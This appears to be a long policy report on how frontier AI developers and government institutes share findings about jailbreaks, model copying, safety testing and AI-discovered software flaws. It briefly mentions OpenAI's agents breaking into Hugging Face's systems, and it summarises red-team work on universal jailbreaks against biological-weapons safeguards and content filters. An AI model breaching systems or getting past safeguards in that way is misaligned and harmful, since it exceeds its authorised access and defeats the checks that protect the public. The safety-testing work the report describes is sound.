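The Frontier Model Forum doesn't disclose how many items members shared, how many of the six contributed, how long an item took to reach the others, or which models anyone repaired as a result. In May 2026 it wrote that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't name any of the improvements. It discloses more about its research fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in one round and over $5.2 million to 11 in the next.

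Confidentiality explains only part of this. Describing an unrepaired jailbreak would help attackers, but publishing the number of jailbreaks shared in a year or the typical delay would not. Such figures would show whether all six companies contribute or whether one or two do most of the sharing, as the free-riding model of Gordon and colleagues would predict. There is no particular reason to doubt that the members exchanged something, but outsiders cannot judge whether it made their models safer, because the only evidence is statements from an organisation that the members control.

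The Forum planned to try sharing with AI developers outside its membership, and to open channels to governments where needed. In May it was still working on both. Sharing with outside developers would address a weakness in the agreement, since a jailbreak that works on six companies' models probably works on xAI's as well.

Companies rate the seriousness of jailbreaks differently, so a company that receives several warnings may not know which to deal with first. The Forum has drafted a common scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to the rating system for ordinary software flaws. Each jailbreak gets a score from 0 to 3 on each of four points: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover.

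The first of these, added capability, matters most. A jailbreak scores 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. It scores 0 if it only gets the model to flood a website with traffic, because criminals already sell that service. The same jailbreak can therefore lose points as other tools improve. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

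### Sharing, reporting and response

Anyone who runs such a channel has to decide what to do when a vulnerability has caused harm. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026, and its slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days later, treat incident response as a third activity, distinct from sharing and reporting. Response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it, usually under time pressure. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead the work.

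Suppose a criminal uses a jailbreak to make one developer's model write ransomware. The developer responds by closing the account and blocking the jailbreak. If the law requires it to notify an authority, it also reports the incident. If it explains the jailbreak to the other members of the Forum, it is sharing information. All three may concern the same few lines of text, but the audience and what the developer risks by disclosing it differ each time.

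The Frontier Model Forum told the workshop that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, which fits its view that reporting duties discourage sharing. It also warns against reporting deadlines so short that a company must explain an incident before understanding the cause, and adds that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the staff or skills to respond.

In the ransomware example, the criminal may turn to another company's model the same afternoon, and that company needs a warning within hours. But the brief describes sharing as preparation for future risks. Its list of outsiders who may help with a response includes lawyers, forensic consultants, government agencies and industry bodies, but no other developers. An urgent warning between competitors doesn't clearly count as either sharing or response, although nothing in the agreement seems to forbid it.

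### Cooperation against copying

The most specific publicly known use of the channel concerns adversarial distillation by an outside opponent. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a more capable one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, collects the answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost, and the developer doesn't have to break into any computer. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. It becomes adversarial when someone copies another company's model on a large scale, against its terms of service.

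American developers have accused Chinese competitors of this since January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. OpenAI and Microsoft alleged that DeepSeek had taken parts of ChatGPT, and OpenAI repeated the charge in a letter to Congress in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models. On 6 April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about such campaigns through the Forum. This account comes from *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief by FDD, a Washington national security institute. According to the brief, the companies planned to detect the campaigns together and report on them publicly.

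Information about copying falls under the agreement's category of threats. Companies can share it much more easily than a fault in their own models, because a company that reports a copying attempt presents itself as the victim. They also have their own reasons to want competitors protected, since a cheap copy of ChatGPT takes customers from Anthropic and Google as well as from OpenAI.

In the worked example, a firm lost 3 points by telling a competitor about a vulnerability. Suppose it loses only 1 point by warning the competitor about copying, which causes little embarrassment, and gains 2 because it will not have to compete with a copy of the competitor's model. It comes out 1 point ahead even if the competitor never returns the favour, so it no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma and can share without trust or repeated exchange.

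Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude only eight months before the agreement on copying. The companies put that dispute aside to deal with suspected copying by others.

Meserole defends the cooperation on safety grounds. Distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so a copy may answer questions that the original would refuse. If the copy's developer releases it for anyone to download, the original company can do nothing about misuse. The concern is reasonable, though it also matches the companies' commercial interests. FDD points out that many of the Chinese models are cheaper than the American ones or free.

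Sharing these warnings still has drawbacks. A company that discovers a copying campaign late has to admit that its monitoring missed it. The evidence is mostly customer records, and FDD expects antitrust law to make the companies cautious about exchanging user data or anything related to prices. If one company wrongly flags a legitimate customer with unusual habits, that customer could lose access to three companies' models at once. The AI-ISAC that the Trump administration had proposed for sharing such warnings still had no launch date.

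FDD published its brief two days after the announcement, so it can describe the plan but not how well it worked. The case is good evidence that competitors will agree to share information about a common enemy, but much weaker evidence about whether they would admit to each other that their own safeguards had failed.

### From Hassabis's proposal to a self-regulator

The Forum's agreement leaves each company to decide what to share and how safe its models need to be. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body that would take over some of these decisions and test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) dates the proposal to 14 July. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Hassabis thought that industry should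 provide most of the money because the work would need first-rate engineers and a lot of computing power.

Hassabis's model was FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA writes rules for its members and can punish those who break them, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis suggested either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulator under federal oversight.

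The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the subject in public. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued that the industry should slow down and coordinate on testing and auditing. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Hassabis replied within the day that the essay pointed in the right direction, and linked it to his own proposal.

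On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the talks. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had been going on since Hassabis's July proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said they had been going on for several weeks. He cited airlines as a precedent for competitors cooperating on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

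By 24 September the three companies were planning to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information got these details from unnamed sources, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her publication had not verified them.

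The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. Stan writes that the order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's fuller summary of the same report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

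SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and set qualifications for auditors. It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into definite standards and make rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work for the government, but some of the planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up. 李 reports that nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

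If SAFA only certified auditors, each company could share its results with its auditor alone. If SAFA tested the models itself, it would hold comparable results from direct competitors and could warn all of them about a common weakness. That would make it a much better-informed broker than the Forum, which knows only what its members volunteer, but the companies would also have more to lose from a leak.

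In the Forum's scheme, a company reports incidents to an independent authority, but SAFA would get its powers from the companies themselves, at least at first. The published accounts of the plan for SAFA don't specify who would read the incident reports, whether competitors would learn anything from them, or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

On 29 September, five days after the report on SAFA, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their AI systems. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #188*, read it as permission for the developers to meet and agree on safety standards. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each company would set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US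 administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these and other milestones, none of which requires a company to tell its competitors what its auditor finds.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but thought the real argument was about who could help draft them and who would benefit. Large companies can pay for expensive tests more easily than small ones, so a body they control could set requirements that keep smaller competitors out, even if each requirement sounds reasonable.

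Others objected to the rules being voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders called for binding international rules, and in September more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration supporting government control over frontier models instead of self-regulation. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*, the UN's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, argued in October that companies and countries cannot rely on "ad hoc arrangements" to share information and report incidents. Zuckerberg, by contrast, objected to common rules. He thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Meta had nevertheless signed the Forum's agreement, so a company may be willing to exchange warnings with competitors without accepting common rules.

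OpenAI responded that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards. In the blog post quoted by Hindustan Times, Lehane argued that AI had reached a stage where companies should consider what they could build voluntarily as an immediate step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the public becomes frightened when it suspects competition will make some companies behave badly. He also wanted a culture of openness about accidents, so that the industry could learn from small ones before a large one happened, CNA reports.

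This is a fair reply to Sanders, because a voluntary body can start work while Congress is still debating and doesn't prevent a later law. It doesn't answer Gomez, because a smaller company might accept that standards are urgent and still want a say in them. The early plans offer such a company some relief, since 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably escape the first round of assessments. But SAFA would decide how capable a model must be before the rules apply, and the planners had not decided who could join.

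Federal supervision would have answered part of Gomez's objection, because a small company could then complain to someone other than its competitors. The three companies dropped federal supervision when the White House order stalled, so their plan lacks an important part of the FINRA model. The White House also asked them to agree among themselves first, which strengthens the objection because the government may later adopt whatever they have written.

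## Government testing institutes as go-betweens

Two government offices, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are well placed to act as brokers because they test models from several competing developers, often before release. They were already doing this while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were still deciding whether their planned standards body would test models itself.

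Both offices date from 2023. CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Neither office can force a developer to submit a model or fix one.

### The voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in 2024. The institute was to receive their new models before and after public release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

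On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI mostly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI now has agreements with five companies, including xAI, which doesn't belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta, a Forum member, isn't one of the five.

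Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the model could do for someone who had got past them. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. A company that gives CAISI a model should therefore expect officials in other agencies to learn the results.

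NIST expects the agreements to lead to voluntary product improvements and to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. NIST doesn't mention warnings to other developers or specify what CAISI may publish about a test. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

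### Weaknesses found in 2025

The most detailed accounts of the institutes' work come from the companies they tested. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after publishing the results of their tests of each other's models.

OpenAI let CAISI test ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI's experts had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked it after its release in July and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The experts at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. They told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business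 day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

Neither the companies' mutual tests nor the Frontier Model Forum's scheme has produced a comparable repair time. But the figure comes from OpenAI, and the flaws were partly ordinary software errors, which engineers can usually fix faster than they can correct a model's behaviour.

Starting in May 2025, UK AISI spent months testing the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI gave them models with some guardrails removed, prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened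 the safeguards and UK AISI attacked them again.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden content. OpenAI doesn't say how long these changes took or whether it resolved every report.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. By then, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers and shown them material that no attacker would have, so some of the weaknesses they found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover.

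Both institutes also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters against jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic supplied models with every level of protection from none to full, along with the design of the filters and a record of known vulnerabilities. The testers could also see the scores the filters gave their messages, so they could tell at once whether a change to an attack had helped. The teams were in contact every day at critical stages.

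Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five types of weakness that the testers found. Anthropic patched one type and improved its detection of two others. It redesigned its safeguards after the testers found a universal jailbreak, because a patch against that one attack would have left similar attacks possible. The latest finding was a jailbreak that the testers had developed with an automated system, and Anthropic was still using it to improve its defences. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many vulnerabilities the testers reported or how quickly it fixed any of them.

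The institutes published almost nothing about these tests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' blog posts, as does the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The companies therefore largely controlled what the public and their competitors learned. Both companies admitted real weaknesses, but mostly ones they had already fixed, and readers cannot tell whether they left out worse ones.

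### Whether findings reach competitors

The public evidence that the tested companies fixed flaws is much stronger than the evidence that anyone warned their competitors. Neither institute's statement on the 2025 tests mentions sharing a finding about one developer with another.

Competitors could read the two blog posts to learn how disguised text had got past Anthropic's filters, then check their own. But the posts appeared about two months after CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, and neither company describes warning anyone else before then. Without a warning, a competitor with the same weakness would have learned of it at the same time as potential attackers. The posts left out the details needed to repeat the attacks, which protected that competitor but also made it harder for its engineers to find the weakness.

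The testers may also carry lessons from one company to the next. UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks at OpenAI and Anthropic during the same months, and a tester who has just got past one company's filters will probably try a similar idea on the other's. If it works, the second company receives a report about its own product and doesn't need to know where the idea came from. Neither institute has said that it works this way, and it would not help with every flaw, since Anthropic describes some of the jailbreaks as tailored to its own defences.

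UK AISI has published at least one pooled finding. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it said it had found "vulnerabilities in every system" it tested (quoted in Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The finding names no company. It may make developers less reluctant to admit a weakness, because they now know their competitors have them too, but it is far too general to help anyone repair a model.

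Government institutes could also turn what they learn into guidance for all developers. In NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, CAISI asked industry and researchers for advice on protecting AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act on their own. Several replies asked for better ways to share information. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a database of AI vulnerabilities like CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The Agentic Futures Initiative wanted firms in different industries to exchange warnings through ISACs. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit cases where an AI agent causes harm using access it was allowed to have. These replies appear in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

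Companies may find it easier to share a defence than a flaw. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic promised in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency.

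### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out a second way for the government to examine unreleased models. The order came after Anthropic's Mythos model showed an unusual ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. It told the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, in consultation with NIST and others.

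According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a developer first submits a model for evaluation. Officials measure its hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. It also provided for what became Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI.

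Developers may work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get a model early, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Mondaq also advises developers to consider who will receive the material they hand over and whether the government will protect their trade secrets. Companies may feel they have little choice about taking part, because refusing could harm their reputation or lead officials to treat them as a security risk.

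The White House finished the framework on time, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later it still had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers outside the process could not see what protection the framework offered, and the public could not tell whether it let agencies pass one company's results to another. Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August asking for a clear policy on restricting access to models. They called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

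CAISI was meanwhile losing influence. In April, the White House had removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had worked there as a researcher but had given up his shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By November the centre, now called CAISSI, still had no permanent director and was publishing no research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared officials might alter or tone down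 findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

CAISI needs money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's by the Associated Press's estimate and a little over a sixth by Transformer's. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the companies whose models it was supposed to test rigorously.

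The difference between the two institutes shows in the reports that companies publish with new models. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported findings that the companies could not or did not want to publish. Either way, a competitor reading these reports learns more from the British tests than from the American ones.

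### The American request to test first

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

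Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. The company said that only selected American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to give others access. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that UK AISI could still test the model later, but by then Anthropic would have missed the chance to strengthen the safeguards before launch. UK AISI did much of its 2025 testing of OpenAI's safeguards before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which suggests how much early testing can matter. The request also weakened the cooperation between the two institutes, which had agreed to share research and model testing.

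The US administration reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed this the next day. He said he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented the country as an honest broker between nations. UK AISI has the staff and money for this role, but it depends on companies that may again withhold early access at Washington's request.

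### A broker in dispute with a participant

The US government spent much of 2026 in conflict with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models it was testing. During contract negotiations with the Defense Department, Anthropic had asked to exclude the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The department did so under two laws.

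Anthropic challenged both designations in court. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the first in March and struck it down on 27 August, finding that the Defense Department had violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the second, so the department can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

The conflict also reached the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the department ordered the company to keep foreigners from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. Harris and Cho record no such controls on a competitor's models.

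Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline. It concludes that the decision came from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders, and that the test had little influence. So there is no good evidence that the government used CAISI's findings against Anthropic. But a developer considering whether to share its test results will notice that the department receiving them can also shut down its product, and that a careful technical assessment may not protect the product.

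In the worked example, a developer lost 3 points by telling another firm about a vulnerability. Suppose it also sees a one in ten chance that the government will respond to the disclosure by blocking a product, which would lose it 40 points. The expected loss from telling rises to 7, and the threshold for continued sharing rises from 0.3 to 0.7. If the government is just as likely to block the product when the developer says nothing, the expected loss from telling falls back to 3. If the government is more likely to block it when the developer says nothing, sharing is safer.

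Anthropic's behaviour fits this reasoning. It renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while suing the government, and in September it appears to have followed the White House's request about UK AISI. Its cooperation is some evidence that technical testing can continue during a political dispute, but weak evidence of trust, because Anthropic may have feared that refusing would make matters worse. OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the government, yet it also restricted access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

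A government in such a dispute can still find a flaw and report it to the developer, as CAISI did in 2025. Passing findings between competitors requires more trust, because a developer has to believe that officials will not favour its rivals or use its admissions against it. Burns's dismissal makes this harder to believe, since his previous job at Anthropic counted against him. Competitors might also have had doubts about a director who had worked there so recently, but that is a reason for clear rules on conflicts of interest. CAISI has no permanent legal standing to protect its staff or findings from political pressure, and bills that would provide it have not passed.

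### Outside evaluators and company secrets

OpenAI and Anthropic could rely more on private evaluators, which, unlike governments, cannot impose export controls. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as the first evaluator to work inside the company under the pledge Anthropic made in September 2026. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies worry that people who see their secrets will take them to competitors.

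One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Another would bar evaluators placed inside one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would reduce leaks but make it harder for evaluators to notice when companies share a weakness.

The companies and the evaluators also disagree about who decides what to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

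Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. However, Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

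Companies have reasonable grounds for some secrecy, because an evaluator's report could expose a working jailbreak or reveal how a competitor might build a similar model. But the same information may be necessary to judge how dangerous the model is, and a company that decides alone what is confidential can remove embarrassing findings along with real secrets. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

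METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits, felt some of this pressure when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits, and received a more complete set of records only on the last. OpenAI removed non-public information from their report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually received, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and left out.

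Staff who talk to evaluators may also be taking a risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was completing contracts with independent assessors. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

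## Gold Eagle, the White House clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI models find in ordinary software. This central office collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, ranks them and coordinates repairs. The American and British institutes, by contrast, look for weaknesses in the AI models themselves.

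### Flaws found faster than people can repair them

In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, and found 2,300 possible flaws. OpenAI's system reproduced 1,700 of them and wrote 948 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. This cost about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per working attack, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one attack of this kind.

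OpenAI is working with the kernel's developers to report the flaws and submit fixes, starting with the most serious. During the ten days of OpenAI's search, other people searching the same code fixed more than 100 other flaws of this kind and publicly discussed about 300 more.

The growth extends beyond Linux. The CVE catalogue of known flaws had added more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by 18 September, according to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026). Submissions had already risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and AI models have since added to the increase. Open-source developers, many of them volunteers, publish their code for anyone to use. They told Cybersecurity Dive that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them, but they can't ignore the reports because some are very accurate.

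Duplicate reports make the work harder. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and one developer's model finds 60 of them and a competitor's finds 50. If the models search independently, both will find about 60 × 50 / 100 = 30 of the same flaws. The software's maintainers then receive 110 reports about 80 flaws. A third model that finds 40 flaws adds only 8 new ones and 32 duplicates.

An office that sees both developers' lists can also estimate how many flaws remain. It multiplies the two totals and divides by the number of flaws in common, which gives 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, so about 20 are still undiscovered. Biologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. But models that work alike probably find the same easy flaws. If the lists had 40 flaws in common instead of 30, the estimated total would be 75, and the office would think the software was safer than it was.

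### Project Glasswing and the AI-ISAC

AI companies tried to deal with this problem before the government did. Gold reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that some delayed the wide release of their most capable models so that selected partners could repair flaws first. Anthropic's coalition for this work, Project Glasswing, started in April 2026, and OpenAI has one called Daybreak. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

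A coalition run by one AI developer is limited because that developer decides who gets early access. Other programmes bring competitors together. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, created Akrites with backing from Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies. Chainguard, a security firm, started Athena with partners that include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. Cybersecurity Dive reports that both programmes involve developers of frontier models and members of the Glasswing and Daybreak coalitions. Rival AI developers were therefore already cooperating on software flaws when the White House launched Gold Eagle.

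The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to exchange warnings about threats to AI security. The centre still had no launch date when the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote about it in April 2026, and the White House's announcement of Gold Eagle three months later doesn't mention it. Gold Eagle would not fully replace an AI-ISAC, because it tracks individual software flaws until they are repaired, while an AI-ISAC could also warn developers about groups that try to misuse or copy their models.

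### Agencies and participants

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June to form the clearinghouse, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, so it launched 12 days late. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with support from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, which helps mainly through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is unrelated to CAISI, the model-testing centre.

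The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, describes three kinds of participants in Gold Eagle. AI developers, or companies that use their models, search software for flaws. Software companies write the repairs. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, install them. All take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to repair a flaw.

The White House declined to name the participants. Anthropic has said it would take part, and a senior official quoted in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* said that closed models such as Mythos would help with the search. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, reports that developers of open-source AI models are also involved. The official announcement mentions only "open-source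 software partners", a much broader group that need not include any AI developer.

### The path of one flaw

Suppose models from two competing developers find the same flaw in an open-source library for opening image files. A specially made image causes the library to write past the end of a block of memory, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. Banks and power companies rely on products that contain the library, but many don't know this because few software makers document the open-source code they use.

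Gold Eagle might have prevented the duplication. One of its tasks is to coordinate scanning, so it could have told the second developer that the first was already searching this library. Mayer Brown points out that the announcement doesn't explain how the programme chooses which software to test. Coordination can also go too far, because a second search can find flaws that the first missed. In the numerical example above, the second model found 20 such flaws.

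Each developer then reports the flaw. In July, the White House said that reports would arrive through VINCE, a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which includes the CERT Coordination Center. In its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the center asks for the product and its version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs, and any tools the finder used. The form accepts one file of up to 10 megabytes. The form is enough for the flaw in the image library but would be a slow way to report the 2,300 possible flaws that OpenAI found in Linux.

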